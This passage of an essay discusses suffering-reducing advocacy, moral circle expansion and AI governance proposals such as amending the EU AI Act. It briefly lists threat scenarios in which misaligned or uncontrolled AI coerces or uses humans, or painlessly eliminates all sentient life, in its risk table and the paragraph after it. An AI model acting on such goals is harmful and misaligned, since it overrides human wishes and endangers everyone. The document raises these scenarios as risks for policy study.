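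This distinction depends on the listener. Tomasik imagines a farmer who thinks African Americans should be slaves and doesn't want anyone to change his mind. By the farmer's standards, even a sound argument harms him. Tomasik replies that the farmer's side has so little power that any compromise would be more than 99 per cent against slavery. That answer works only because opponents of slavery have already won, and a compromise weighted by power would have looked very different in 1750.

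The example shows that the zero-sum objection is incomplete. A compromise among the powerful gives weight to animals and digital minds only if somebody with power cares about them. The objection treats advocacy as a transfer between human factions, which leaves out the animals and digital minds themselves, and they may have far more at stake than either faction.

Baumann adds in his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk that altruistic values are almost never exact opposites, since nobody wants to minimise everyone's welfare. A reader objected that people who start to care about animals will spend less on humans, and that promoting concern about s-risks probably redirects existing altruists without creating new ones. The reader suggested publishing arguments on both sides and sincerely asking what was missing, much as the Effective Altruism Foundation's guidelines later recommended.

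The objection is strong when a suffering reducer tries to win over an altruist who wants to fill the galaxy with happy people, but much weaker when they try to persuade an indifferent company to avoid a painful training method that saves it very little money.

### Whether the gains would last

People have campaigned for many causes that are now forgotten. Values might return to an equilibrium after advocates shift them, as an ecosystem can after a disturbance. If so, advocates today would have no influence on an AI built decades from now.

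This problem is less severe for advocacy than for a permanent ban. The ban has to hold for as long as anyone could build superintelligence, whereas a gain in compassion may only need to last until someone sets the goals of an AI that will protect those goals from change. If 5 per cent of the gain fades each year, 60 per cent remains after ten years and 8 per cent after fifty. The sooner such an AI is built, the more of the gain survives, but the less time advocates have to achieve it. If Vinding is right that no single system will take over, this may never happen, and each generation of advocates will have to renew the work.

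Baumann also replies that people persuaded by advocates can act on their values at a decisive time, even if society as a whole later reverts. He points to democracy, feminism and anti-racism as large changes that campaigners helped bring about.

Anthis and Paez argue that most of the evidence favours a moral movement as the cause of abolition. They point out that the British slave trade was highly profitable in the years before Parliament outlawed it in 1807, which counts against the more sceptical view that slavery ended because industry made slaves obsolete. This is useful evidence that advocates can defeat a profitable industry, which matters if AI companies' customers profit from cruelty.

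Anthis and Paez also think that extending moral concern to one group makes it easier to extend it to the next. They note that William Wilberforce, who fought the slave trade, also helped found the Royal Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals. But someone with broad sympathies would probably join both causes even if neither helped the other, so his career is weak evidence that concern for animals today will lead to concern for digital minds.

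Waiting is also risky because advanced AI could weaken the advocates. In *The Animal Gap in AI Governance*, written for the Center for Reducing Suffering, Stewart imagines mass job losses that leave animal advocates without money or time, while the industries they oppose use AI to produce highly persuasive advertising. Convincing fakes might also lead people to dismiss real footage of abuse.

### Campaigns that backfire

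An aggressive campaign can create its own opposition. Baumann's example is the Westboro Baptist Church, whose hostility to gay people may have produced more gay rights activists. He considers effective altruism and concern for animals less likely to provoke such a reaction, because most people who disagree with these ideas don't feel threatened by them. In his overview, he still advises against very controversial methods, both because of the damage to reputation and because he thinks a severe conflict involving an altruistic movement could itself lead to an s-risk.

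Successful advocacy could also make things worse. In *Moral Circle Expansion Might Increase Future Suffering*, Vinding quotes Tomasik's observation that most people who care about wild animals want to preserve their habitats, which would also preserve the suffering in them. People who came to care about digital minds might likewise want to create as many happy ones as possible, and some of those minds would be miserable.

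Baumann's remedy is to promote suffering-focused ethics alongside a wider moral circle. But the message that most reliably reduces suffering also conflicts most directly with other people's values. The Center on Long-Term Risk's beginner's guide mentions advocating norms against taking risks of large-scale suffering, which may be a middle course. People who want a large and happy future could accept such a norm, and it would still discourage them from creating vast numbers of minds before anyone knew how to keep those minds from suffering.

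### From values to policy

Some suffering reducers now want AI rules to reflect these concerns. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *The Case for Suffering-Focused AI Governance* proposes a field that would study how laws, institutions and norms for AI could best reduce suffering. Its researchers would compare problems by how important they are, how easy they are to solve and how much attention they already get. They would also study how to adapt mainstream proposals, which mostly address dangers such as cyberattacks, bioweapons and extinction. For example, a law that required companies to assess a model for bioweapons risk could also require them to assess its likely effects on animals.

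Leighton, who directs the Organisation for the Prevention of Intense Suffering, wants suffering prevention to be central to government. His examples in *Governing to prevent the worst suffering* range from dying patients who can't get morphine to autonomous weapons without an off switch. In a paper released in July 2026, he and Veldran apply the idea to AI, urging policymakers and developers to make preventing suffering a priority and to assess how AI systems affect it. They sort the dangers into three categories and consider the third almost entirely overlooked.

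| Category | Some of the scenarios |
|---|---|
| Human misuse of AI | Government repression, autonomous weapons, unemployment, more intensive factory farming, AI systems that suffer as a by-product |
| Uncontrolled, misaligned AI | Using humans as resources, hurting people to make them obey, a "benevolent" elimination of all sentient life |
| Uncontrolled AI aligned with flawed values | Locking in the status quo, pursuing targets that ignore suffering, creating digital suffering as a by-product or a weapon |

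The list covers much more than s-risks. Unemployment is a serious harm but tiny on a cosmic scale, so a regulator who worked through the table from the top might never reach the dangers that worry Gloor or Tomasik. The "benevolent" elimination of life is also a warning to suffering reducers, because an AI whose only goal was to prevent suffering might kill everyone painlessly. Advocates therefore have reason to promote respect for what people want as well as concern for their pain.

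### Restrictions short of a ban

The Center for Reducing Suffering says its new field might support "restrictions and guardrails on the use of AI", among other measures. Such governance work lies between shaping AI and banning it. Legislators would forbid particular uses or methods, but companies could keep developing more capable systems.

A suffering reducer could support several such restrictions without wanting to stop superintelligence. Baumann suggests that United Nations conventions could outlaw the use of AI for threats. Metzinger's proposed moratorium on artificial consciousness is more ambitious. Limits on the speed of AI development, like those in some of the bills before Congress, might help too. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* argues that AIs "built in a hurry" are less likely to include safeguards against simulations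 and software that suffer.

The European Union's founding treaties already require its policies on technological development to pay full regard to the welfare of animals as sentient beings. Stewart proposes amending the EU's AI Act to match, by including risks to animals in the assessments it requires and banning AI systems that directly inflict suffering on them.

This proposal avoids some of the main objections to a permanent ban. It would do some good even if much of the world ignored it. A rule that covers a tenth of the world's farms can prevent up to a tenth of the suffering it targets, provided those farms don't move elsewhere. A ban on superintelligence, by contrast, might prevent nothing even if it bound nine-tenths of developers. A company that obeyed the animal rule would also lose only one kind of business, and would not leave the most powerful technology to less careful rivals.

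The amendment's effect would depend heavily on the word "directly". Software that adjusts feed and ventilation so that a farmer can keep more chickens in each shed doesn't directly hurt any of them, though it could add more suffering than a machine that handles them roughly. Legislators could widen the wording to cover such software, but the farming industry would then have much more reason to fight the amendment.

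The amendment would do little directly about astronomical suffering. It would help mostly by setting a precedent, because legislators who had banned one use of AI to protect chickens might find it easier to ban another to protect digital minds. That depends on moral spillover, for which Anthis and Paez have only modest evidence. The rule would also leave companies free to build a superintelligence, which might be beyond the reach of European law.
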